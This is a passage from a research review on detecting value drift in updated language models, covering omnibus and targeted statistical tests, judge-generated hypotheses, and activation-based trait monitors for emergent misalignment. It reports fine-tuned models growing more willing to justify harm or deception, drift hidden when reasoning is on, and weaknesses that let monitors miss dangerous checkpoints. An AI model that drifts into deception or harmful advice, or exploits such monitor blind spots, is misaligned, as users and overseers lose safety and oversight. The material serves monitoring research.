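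The retest has to be large enough to detect this smaller effect. With the same number of replies as before, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true fall of 5 points only about 35% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about four times as many replies.

A tester can check whether the difference on the original prompts was real by collecting new replies to them, and whether it extends to other prompts by using new ones, such as the new questions in Kaplan's retest. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would repeat it in either retest, so the tester should also read some of the replies.

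Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built retesting into their method. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes one difference between the two models being compared. Another language model then reads that hypothesis along with replies to other prompts in the group. Without being told who wrote each reply, it rates which of the two models the reply fits better. A statistical test checks whether the ratings separate the two models.

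Testing 135 hypotheses at the 5% level would produce about seven false findings if nothing had changed. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts every hypothesis up to that rank. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses at or below 5%.

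They applied the method to three altered models. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Prompts about personality and values | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Ten edits to factual knowledge | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
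| Removal of knowledge about Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 |

The zero is reassuring because it shows that the method does not report differences between every pair of models. The factual edits had the most surprising effects. The edited model drifted into discussing the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because the edits included facts about that region. It also seemed more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers had found almost no change in the same model.

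The evidence for that ethical change is weaker than the number of accepted hypotheses suggests. A hypothesis often combines several differences and can pass because of only one. For example, "wordier and less honest" would pass if the new model were only wordier. The ethical change appears in a summary that a language model wrote from the accepted hypotheses, and Pope and colleagues did not test that summary separately. To check for the ethical change, a tester could split each hypothesis into single claims and test the claim about honesty on its own.

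### How often do these methods find a change in values?

Comparisons between two versions of a commercial model have so far found differences in style. Kempf and colleagues compared the two Gemini versions, and all six example findings they list concern presentation, such as headings, tables, mathematical notation and a more narrative tone. They confirmed by counting that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The tokens on which the two versions disagreed most also mainly concerned formatting, such as whether a heading used hash signs or bold type.

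*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) found even finer differences between models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families, using about 80 million words of text. The method groups words that one model predicts better than another. The groups included "were" in phrases such as "if you were", and exclamation marks after emotional statements. However, the method measures how well models predict existing text, so it is unlikely to reveal much about values.

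Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. The averages were between 1.8 and 2.7. They told the models to mark down purely stylistic differences, so the low averages partly reflect how common those differences were. But the ratings are a poor filter. "Provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" scored only 2.67, while the autoencoder method's longer description of similar behaviour scored 4.33.

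The clearest findings about values come from easier comparisons. Researchers had deliberately trained the Qwen model on risky financial advice. The party-alignment and American-exceptionalism features separated models from different companies, and Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected such differences from earlier research. They had not expected the copyright feature, but it concerns a refusal policy more than a broad value. The edited Llama model is the best example of an unexpected change in values between two versions of one model, but it depends on the untested summary.

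None of these studies estimates how often ordinary updates change a model's values, so it is unclear whether they find mostly stylistic changes because value changes are rare or because the methods miss them. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts likely to bring out the behaviour of interest. This should produce more findings about values, but the tester has to guess in advance where the values might have changed.

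## What can readings of internal activations add?

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for drift before the model generates any text. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes thousands of activations for every token, and an update that changes the model's replies nearly always changes these activations too. Researchers can use them for targeted tests, which measure movement along directions that represent named traits, and for omnibus tests, which measure the total size of the movement.

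### Finding a trait direction

Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known directions of this kind, called persona vectors, in 2025. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies their method to 240 traits. For each trait, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under each prompt, and a judge scores how strongly each reply shows the trait. If the scores differ clearly, the researchers average the activations over each set of replies and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector points from replies without the trait towards replies with it.

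Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a cheaper version that needs no replies. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would start to answer. Five encouraging system prompts, five discouraging ones and 30 questions give 150 readings of each kind. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages, the trait direction is

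d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖,

where the division gives d a length of 1. The researchers calculate d once, from the model before fine-tuning. To measure drift, they run 115 prompts that don't mention the traits through the old and new models, average each model's activations, and compute

Δs = (h̄_new − h̄_old)·d.

A positive value means that the model has moved towards the trait. (They also divide by the length of h̄_old, because some models have much larger activations than others.)

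The omnibus counterpart is ‖h̄_new − h̄_old‖, the length of the whole shift, which is the MMD between the two models' activations under a linear kernel. Suppose a model had only two activations, and their averages were (5, 4) with a trait and (2, 0) without it. The trait direction would be (0.6, 0.8). An update that shifts the average by (0.6, 0.8) and one that shifts it by (0.8, −0.6) both produce a total change of 1, but the first moves the model 1 unit along the trait direction and the second moves it 0 units.

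A tester who has both sets of weights can compare the files to find out whether anything changed, so the total is mainly useful for measuring how large the change is. The total can also miss a change, because opposite shifts on different prompts cancel in the average.

### Seven traits and their predictions

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits to detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence.

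The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, arithmetic problems, and a mostly benign mixture in which the assistant complied with some harmful requests. They saved 13 snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, during each training run and had each checkpoint answer 72 questions. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its usable replies to be misaligned.

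For each model, the researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven movements. They tested it on three new datasets, containing risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The number sequences turned out not to make the models misaligned. The table compares this method with simpler signals on the 468 new checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

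| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

At the same false alarm rate, the omnibus measure missed 13 times as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven trait directions did. Having seven numbers instead of one does not explain the gap, because seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

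The checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.4% to 3.6%. The labels are also noisy near the threshold, because a rate of 6% measured on 72 replies has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The monitor's main advantage is efficiency, since each check requires no generated replies and no judge.

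### When arithmetic looks like bad medical advice

Each finished training run gives seven shifts, one along each trait direction. Nghiem and colleagues found that a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in these shifts across runs. Models that moved along it mainly had lower readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and higher ones for power-seeking. The percentage is high partly because the trait directions overlap. When the researchers replaced the real shifts with random ones of the same size, one axis accounted for up to 54.5% of the variance in 95% of simulations.

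Harmless training also moved models along this axis. In Llama and Gemma, training on arithmetic and training on harmful medical advice both produced shifts nearly parallel to the axis (cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means parallel), and the shifts differed only in size. In Mistral and Qwen, direction also helped to distinguish the two kinds of training, although arithmetic wasn't entirely harmless for Mistral, which crossed the 6% threshold at nine checkpoints.

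One likely reason is that fine-tuning has effects that don't depend on its content. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained 24 copies of a Qwen model, each to show a different trait. A shared component made up about half the length of each copy's shift in activations. Every pair of shifts pointed partly in the same direction, even when the traits were opposites in behaviour.

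Some of this shared movement may be a real change in values. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, Hunter and colleagues found that the typical side effects of fine-tuning made the model more like its base model, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant. Even training on examples chosen to teach no particular trait made it show slightly less care for users and refuse slightly fewer harmful requests.

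Distance along the main axis is not enough to identify dangerous training. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' Llama runs moved equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned replies and the one trained on misinformation gave 29.2%. A monitor that used only this distance missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The random forest can separate such runs because it uses all seven readings together. For example, it can treat the same fall in harmlessness differently depending on the change in honesty.

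To check that the monitor responded to harmful content, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on stories about extreme sports, one with reckless replies and the other with safety-conscious replies to the same prompts. In Llama, the safe training moved the seven readings 72% as far as the reckless training did, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate of 3.4% after safe training and 16.3% after reckless training. The actual rates were 0% and 22.2%. Across all checkpoints of the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

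### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

Kaplan used the same code to take internal readings from models trained on different shares of harmful medical advice. The table compares the power-seeking reading with the behavioural self-interest test for Qwen3.5-9B. Drift is the change in the aligned rate, in percentage points, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice. The table gives the reading as a percentage of its shift in the copy trained only on harmful advice.

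| Harmful share of training data | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off | Power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, harmful training data seems to have little effect on the model until it makes up nearly all the data. With reasoning off, the drift and the internal reading both grow steadily as the harmful share rises, and at a share of 75% each has reached 71% of its full shift. The same model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

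This agreement is partly because Kaplan took the readings at the end of the prompt with reasoning off. The readings show what the model has learned to do when it answers directly, but they do not predict what it will say after reasoning.

A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a further experiment on the model trained on 75% harmful advice, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to reduce the drift, but by less than half as much.

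Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in under 2% of replies, so the model does not appear to have been concealing bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the effects of the original safety training. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

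Tests of outputs compare a separate P and Q for each configuration. A targeted or omnibus test run with reasoning on therefore cannot show how the same weights behave with reasoning off.

Even with reasoning on, an omnibus test would probably have detected a change here. The original Qwen almost never used up its token allowance before answering, but the copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Because training on correct advice alone had this effect, detecting it would provide little evidence about values.

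A tester without access to activations can recover much of the missing information by switching reasoning off, if the service allows it. But testers should check both settings, because reasoning does not always make a model safer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models and found more misaligned behaviour with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate on the HarmBench benchmark was 30.2% with reasoning and 4.5% without.

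### Access and calibration

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so only the developer and any auditors it gives access to can use these methods on those models.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also needs labelled examples of safe and dangerous training, and it can fail when the training method or the model changes. The original experiments trained a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on the larger model reduced the misses to 16.4%.

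A monitor calibrated on healthy models never raised an alarm when training began from a model that was already misaligned. This is a serious weakness when tracking a series of updates, because an early failure could make later ones harder to detect.

### Traits still have to be named

Whether the monitor works at all can depend on which traits it uses. When Nghiem and colleagues used only harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness, it missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint, but with honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility it did as well as with all seven traits. The monitor also depends on its training examples. When these included no harmful advice or reckless sports, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in the harmful-advice runs.

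A tester can also study the total shift without specifying a trait. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning changed a model's activations, averaging over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they added this average change to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent with these results identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models.

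The method worked so well partly because each model was trained on a single narrow topic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, and broad chat training left few or none. Ordinary commercial updates are probably closer to these harder cases.

### What a direction means

A direction is named after the prompts used to produce it, and those prompts may differ in more than one way. For power-seeking, one of Nghiem and colleagues' encouraging prompts tells the model to maximise its influence, while a discouraging one tells it to defer to human oversight. The direction may therefore capture deference to oversight as much as power-seeking.

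In Kaplan's measurements, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading even though the model's behaviour had not become more self-interested. Harmful content added a shift only about half as large. The reading was sensitive to fine-tuning in general, so it indicated harm only when compared with the copy trained on correct advice. Training noise affects even that comparison, since two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would be far too narrow.

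Some activation directions track behaviour much better than others. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), an "impolite" direction separated contemptuous replies from others almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve 0.98). A "sycophantic" direction was close to chance (0.57) at separating replies that pushed back against the user from those that did not.

Fine-tuning may also change what a direction represents, so a reading along the old model's direction could mislead. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of trait directions still holds after fine-tuning. A tester could steer the new model along the old direction and check whether the named trait still becomes stronger.

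## How can the two kinds of test be combined?

A single test can combine the two approaches by covering several named values at once, or by giving named values priority while staying sensitive to large changes elsewhere. A tester can also run both kinds of test and decide in advance how to act on each combination of results.

### Testing several scores together

Suppose a judge scores every reply on p values, such as honesty and acceptance of oversight. For each of n questions, the tester subtracts the old model's average scores from the new model's, which gives a list of p differences. Hotelling's test combines the lists into one number,

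T² = n d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄,

where d̄ is the average of the n lists and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each difference varies between questions and how the differences vary together. With one score, T² is the square of the ordinary paired t-statistic. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) uses the test on paired texts, alongside the energy test. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), which tracks how words change meaning in scientific papers, describes T² as a Mahalanobis distance between two averages. This is a distance in units of noise that also allows for correlation.

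Allowing for correlation can matter a lot. In an invented example with many questions, the noise in the honesty and oversight scores has a correlation of 0.6, so chance usually moves both scores in the same direction. If honesty falls by 1.5 standard errors and oversight rises by 1.5, neither change is significant alone, and the average of the two scores stays the same. But T² is about 11, with a p-value of 0.004. If both scores had fallen by 1.5 standard errors, T² would be only 2.8, with a p-value of about 0.25. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall alignment score hid a change in one trait, which a test like this is less likely to do.

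Each added score reduces power somewhat. The table compares Hotelling's test on seven independent scores with seven separate two-sided tests, each at a threshold of 0.05/7 to correct for the number of tests.

| Change | Hotelling's test | Seven separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| One score shifts by 3 standard errors | 55% | 64% |
| A shift of the same total length, spread evenly over all seven scores | 55% | 35% |

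Futschik, Taus and Zehetmayer (2017), in *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis*, found a similar pattern when they combined p-values from ten independent tests. The Bonferroni method, which uses only the smallest p-value, was among the best when one null hypothesis was false. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, did better when many were false. They proposed adding the logarithms one at a time, starting with the smallest p-value, and using whichever partial sum is most unusual. In one set of simulations, this method had at least 63% power in every scenario, while the minimum was 49% for Fisher's method and 41% for Bonferroni. The method assumes independent p-values, but scores from the same replies are usually correlated.

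### From one score to many with a kernel

An MMD test can also work on a vector of scores. If s(y) is the list of scores for reply y and A is a matrix of weights, the kernel k(y, y′) = s(y)ᵀA s(y′) gives

MMD² = (a − b)ᵀA(a − b),

where a and b are the two models' average scores. With one score and a weight of 1, this is the single-score kernel described earlier, which turns the MMD test into a two-sided targeted test. If average honesty falls from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, the squared MMD is 0.2² = 0.04. If A is instead the inverse covariance matrix, the MMD is Hotelling's distance.

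Both of these versions compare only averages. Suppose half of an old model's replies are honest but harsh and the other half are kind but dishonest. Half of the new model's replies are honest and kind, and the other half are neither. Honesty and kindness each average 50% in both models, so Hotelling's test would not detect the difference. An MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on the two scores can detect it, because it compares how the scores occur together.

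Like any targeted test, a test on a vector of scores can detect only changes that affect the scores. This excludes most formatting changes, but also changes in values that nobody scored.

### Giving named values priority

A tester who wants some protection against unnamed changes can add other features but give them less weight. Bickel, Ritov and Stoker (2006), in *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses*, developed the theory of this approach for checking whether a sample fits a statistical model. They accepted Janssen's conclusion that no test can have reasonable power in more than a few unrelated directions. They therefore recommended concentrating power on the few directions that matter most to the investigator and reserving some for large departures elsewhere. Their test statistic can be a weighted sum of squared differences or the largest weighted difference.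 They expected the method to extend easily to two samples.

The earlier example with an honesty score and 99 other features shows how little a tester can lose by using both tests. The tester could split the 5% false alarm rate, allowing 4% for a one-sided honesty test and 1% for a chi-squared test on the other 99 features.

| Change | Honesty test alone | Chi-squared test on all 100 features | Divided allowance |
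|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty falls by 3 standard errors | 91% | 16% | 90% |
| Other features shift by 7 standard errors in total | 5% | 90% | 75% |

The divided test detects the fall in honesty almost as often as the honesty test does, and usually detects the other change too. A kernel method called MMDAgg, described in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), applies the same principle. The tester chooses several kernels, and the method rejects the null hypothesis if the result for any one of them exceeds an adjusted cut-off. One kernel could use an honesty score and another could use embeddings.

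In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar combination on real data. They built two betting tests, which accumulate wealth as evidence of a change grows. One monitors embeddings for changes. The other uses a language model to read the data so far and propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance. They then averaged the wealth of the two tests. Because wealth is never negative, either test can trigger an alarm alone by reaching twice the usual threshold.

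The question-based test was fastest when the share of reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The embedding test did better on notes from an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes for doctors, after an update reorganised and shortened its drafts. The average of the two was the fastest or second fastest in every experiment. But the hospital's AI team found the question-based results more useful, because they showed that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content. None of the experiments tested for changes in a model's values, so they support the general approach but don't show how well it would detect value drift.

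### Twenty updates under different rules

The simplest ways to combine the two tests are to raise an alarm when either test does, or only when both do. In a hypothetical example, a developer makes 20 updates. Eighteen change only style, one shifts a named value and one shifts an unnamed value. The omnibus test raises an alarm for 90% of updates of each kind. The targeted test raises an alarm for 90% of shifts in the named value and 5% of all other updates. If the two tests' errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

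| Rule | Needless alarms, out of 18 | Value changes detected, out of 2 | Share of alarms involving a value change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnibus test only | 16.2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Targeted test only | 0.9 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Either test | 16.3 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Both tests | 0.8 | 0.86 | 51% |

Flagging a change when either test raises an alarm gives almost the same results as using the omnibus test alone. Requiring both alarms is no better than using the targeted test alone, because the omnibus test discards a random tenth of the targeted test's alarms. Like the targeted test, this rule usually misses the unnamed change, which it has less than a 5% chance of flagging.

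Two tests on the same replies are unlikely to be fully independent, but this barely affects the conclusion. No matter how their errors are related, the "either" rule would produce between 16.2 and 17.1 needless alarms, and the "both" rule would detect at most 0.95 of the two value changes.

A third rule is to treat an omnibus alarm as a reason to investigate, using the methods for finding out what changed. The results then depend on how good the investigation is. Suppose investigators identify a real value change 60% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If the developer also acts on every targeted alarm, it can expect to detect about 1.5 value changes and have about 1.7 needless alarms. Of the three rules, only this one has a good chance of finding the unnamed change without producing many needless alarms.

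With this rule, the developer should expect 18 investigations for 20 updates. That is only two fewer than investigating every update, so the developer might as well investigate them all. The rule is much more efficient for a model that rarely changes. If only one of 100 checks follows a real change and the false alarm rate is 5%, the omnibus test would trigger about six investigations.

### A detector that needs two signals

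Requiring both signals has worked better in one related setting. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a hospital patient will be readmitted. The models stay fixed, but new data may shift away from the data they were meant for. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, and as benign otherwise.

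Their first signal comes from briefly training part of the model to disagree with its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on a small set of labelled old cases. This is easier when the new data are unlike the old, so an unusually low error on the old cases indicates a shift. But this signal often reacts to benign shifts. The second signal is an estimated drop in confidence,

average probability of the correct answer on old data − average probability of the model's chosen answer on new data.

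The combined detector raises an alarm only if both signals pass their thresholds. The table gives averages over seven benign and eight harmful shifts.

| Detector | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Confidence drop only | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Both signals | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Compared with the first signal alone, the combination removed most of the needless alarms and missed few additional harmful shifts. On the diabetes data, silence rose from 0 to 1. However, the confidence drop alone detected far more harmful shifts than the combination, with somewhat more alarms on benign ones. The main benefit therefore seems to come from adding a signal that tracks harm well. Nguyen and colleagues keep the first signal as their primary test because its false alarm rate has a guaranteed limit when the data have not changed. The combination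 keeps this guarantee because its false alarm rate can never exceed that of either signal alone.

A similar detector may not work as well for value drift, for several reasons. Harm in these experiments meant lower accuracy, which the researchers could check against correct answers. A drop in confidence is a plausible sign of lower accuracy, but a model can be just as confident when it flatters or deceives. An update may also change the model's confidence directly, whereas the tabular models stayed the same. Even in the original experiments, the confidence signal failed on a bank marketing dataset, where confidence collapsed although the shift was benign.

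A more basic problem is that the first signal can miss a change in the correct answers if the input data stay the same. When the researchers made such a change, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, yet on nine of ten datasets the signal performed about the same as with no shift. For value drift, the second signal would have to be something like a targeted test, which would again miss drift in values that nobody had named.

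### What each pair of results means

A tester who runs both tests learns more by keeping the results separate than by merging them into one alarm.

| Omnibus test | Targeted test | What the results support | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The replies have changed, and the named value has probably shifted. A new style may instead have changed the judge's errors. | Retest the value on new replies and questions, and check the judge by hand on replies from both models. Look for other changes as well. |
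| Alarm | No alarm | The replies have changed, but there is no clear evidence of a shift in the named value. The cause could be style or an unnamed value. | Calculate how large a shift in the named value the data still allow. Investigate what changed, and add any newly found value to the targeted tests. |
| No alarm | Alarm | The named value may have shifted too little for the omnibus test to detect. Chance or a change in the judge could also explain the result. | Score both sets of replies again with the same judge, then retest on new replies. |
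| No alarm | No alarm | Neither test found a change on these prompts and settings. | Report the smallest change each test could reliably detect. Vary the prompts and settings in later tests. |

It would be a mistake to dismiss a targeted alarm because the omnibus test did not raise one. A true shift in an average score means that the output distributions differ, but a weak omnibus test can easily miss the difference. In the example with 100 features, the honesty test detects the fall in honesty 91% of the time and the chi-squared test detects it 16% of the time, so the honesty test must raise the only alarm in at least 75% of cases.

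The judge also needs to be checked. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judge models score the same machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. If a tester scored 200 old replies with one judge and 200 new replies with another, a shift of that size would be 3.3 standard errors, enough to trigger an alarm about nine times in ten even if the replies had not changed. An omnibus test on the replies themselves would be unaffected because it does not use the judge.

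A new judge can also hide a change. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals in the main comparison the same score, although it wrote specific comments about each one. A targeted test with such a judge would have little power, so a real shift could set off only the omnibus test. Rescoring both sets of replies with this judge would not solve the problem.

Zhang and Yang therefore recommend trying a new judge on a fixed set of examples first, which takes about 200 calls. The tester first checks whether the judge still gives a useful range of scores, and should not use it if it doesn't. If the range is still useful but the judge ranks the examples in a substantially different order, the tester should rescore the old material. If the scores have only moved up or down together, a simple correction is enough. This protocol gave the expected diagnosis on two further pairs of judges, but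 the thresholds may need adjusting for judges that score values.

### A design for an outside auditor

If a regulator certifies a model on the condition that it stays the same, the omnibus test should come first, with little or no tolerance for change. An alarm about formatting is useful in this case, because any change means that the certified model may no longer be the one in use. Richter and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator may want to forbid any change in a behaviour, while a developer may accept small ones.

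The auditor can run a cheap check often, with a threshold corrected for repeated testing, and follow any alarm with a larger omnibus test and a full set of targeted tests. Log-probability tracking and B3IT, the two methods that detect changes from a single token, are cheap enough for the first step. Such checks are needed even for models whose parameters are public. Users might expect these models to be especially stable, but they accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study.

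The auditor should also run targeted tests on a schedule, whether or not the first-token check detects a change. For example, a new safety filter that affects only medical questions might not change the first token after "x". Because the provider may later withdraw the original model, the auditor needs to store plenty of replies at certification for later comparisons, with reasoning both on and off where the service allows it.

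An alarm from an omnibus test gives the auditor grounds to ask the provider for an explanation and repeat the certification tests, but it doesn't show that the model has become less safe.

### A design for a developer

A developer who updates a model on purpose already knows that P and Q differ, so a yes-or-no omnibus result adds almost nothing. The developer should use targeted tests to decide whether the update can go ahead. For each important value, they can set the largest acceptable shift in advance and require evidence that the true shift is smaller.

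To choose a tolerance for translation quality, Richter and colleagues measured how much Llama 3's scores changed when the prompt included a few worked examples. The average score rose from 0.168 to 0.177, and they used the corresponding distance between the score distributions, 0.0072, as the tolerance. They leave open how to set a joint tolerance for several behaviours. For now, a developer can test each behaviour separately with its own tolerance and divide the allowed false alarm rate among the tests.

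The omnibus test can still help the developer decide which updates to investigate. The size of the distance is more useful than the p-value, because the developer can compare it with the distances from earlier updates, after applying any controls for style. If an update meant to be minor moves the replies further than a major one did, it deserves closer investigation. A small distance is weaker evidence that values have not changed, since a change in values may contribute little to the total distance.

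*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a measure that is easier to act on. The developer sorts each system response into a type, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person, and calculates

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions give different types of response.

D counts changes in opposite directions, which can cancel out in a comparison of averages. It also gives the developer a list of requests to read. *RADE* recommends using both a fixed and a fresh set of requests, and stresses that a change is not necessarily a failure, because the new response may be better. D cannot detect a change in an answer's content if the answer's type stays the same, so the developer still needs targeted scores.

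D also needs a null comparison, because an unchanged model may treat the same request differently on two occasions. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If that rate were 7%, a D of 8% after an update would be weak evidence of change, although the developer might still want to read the requests involved.
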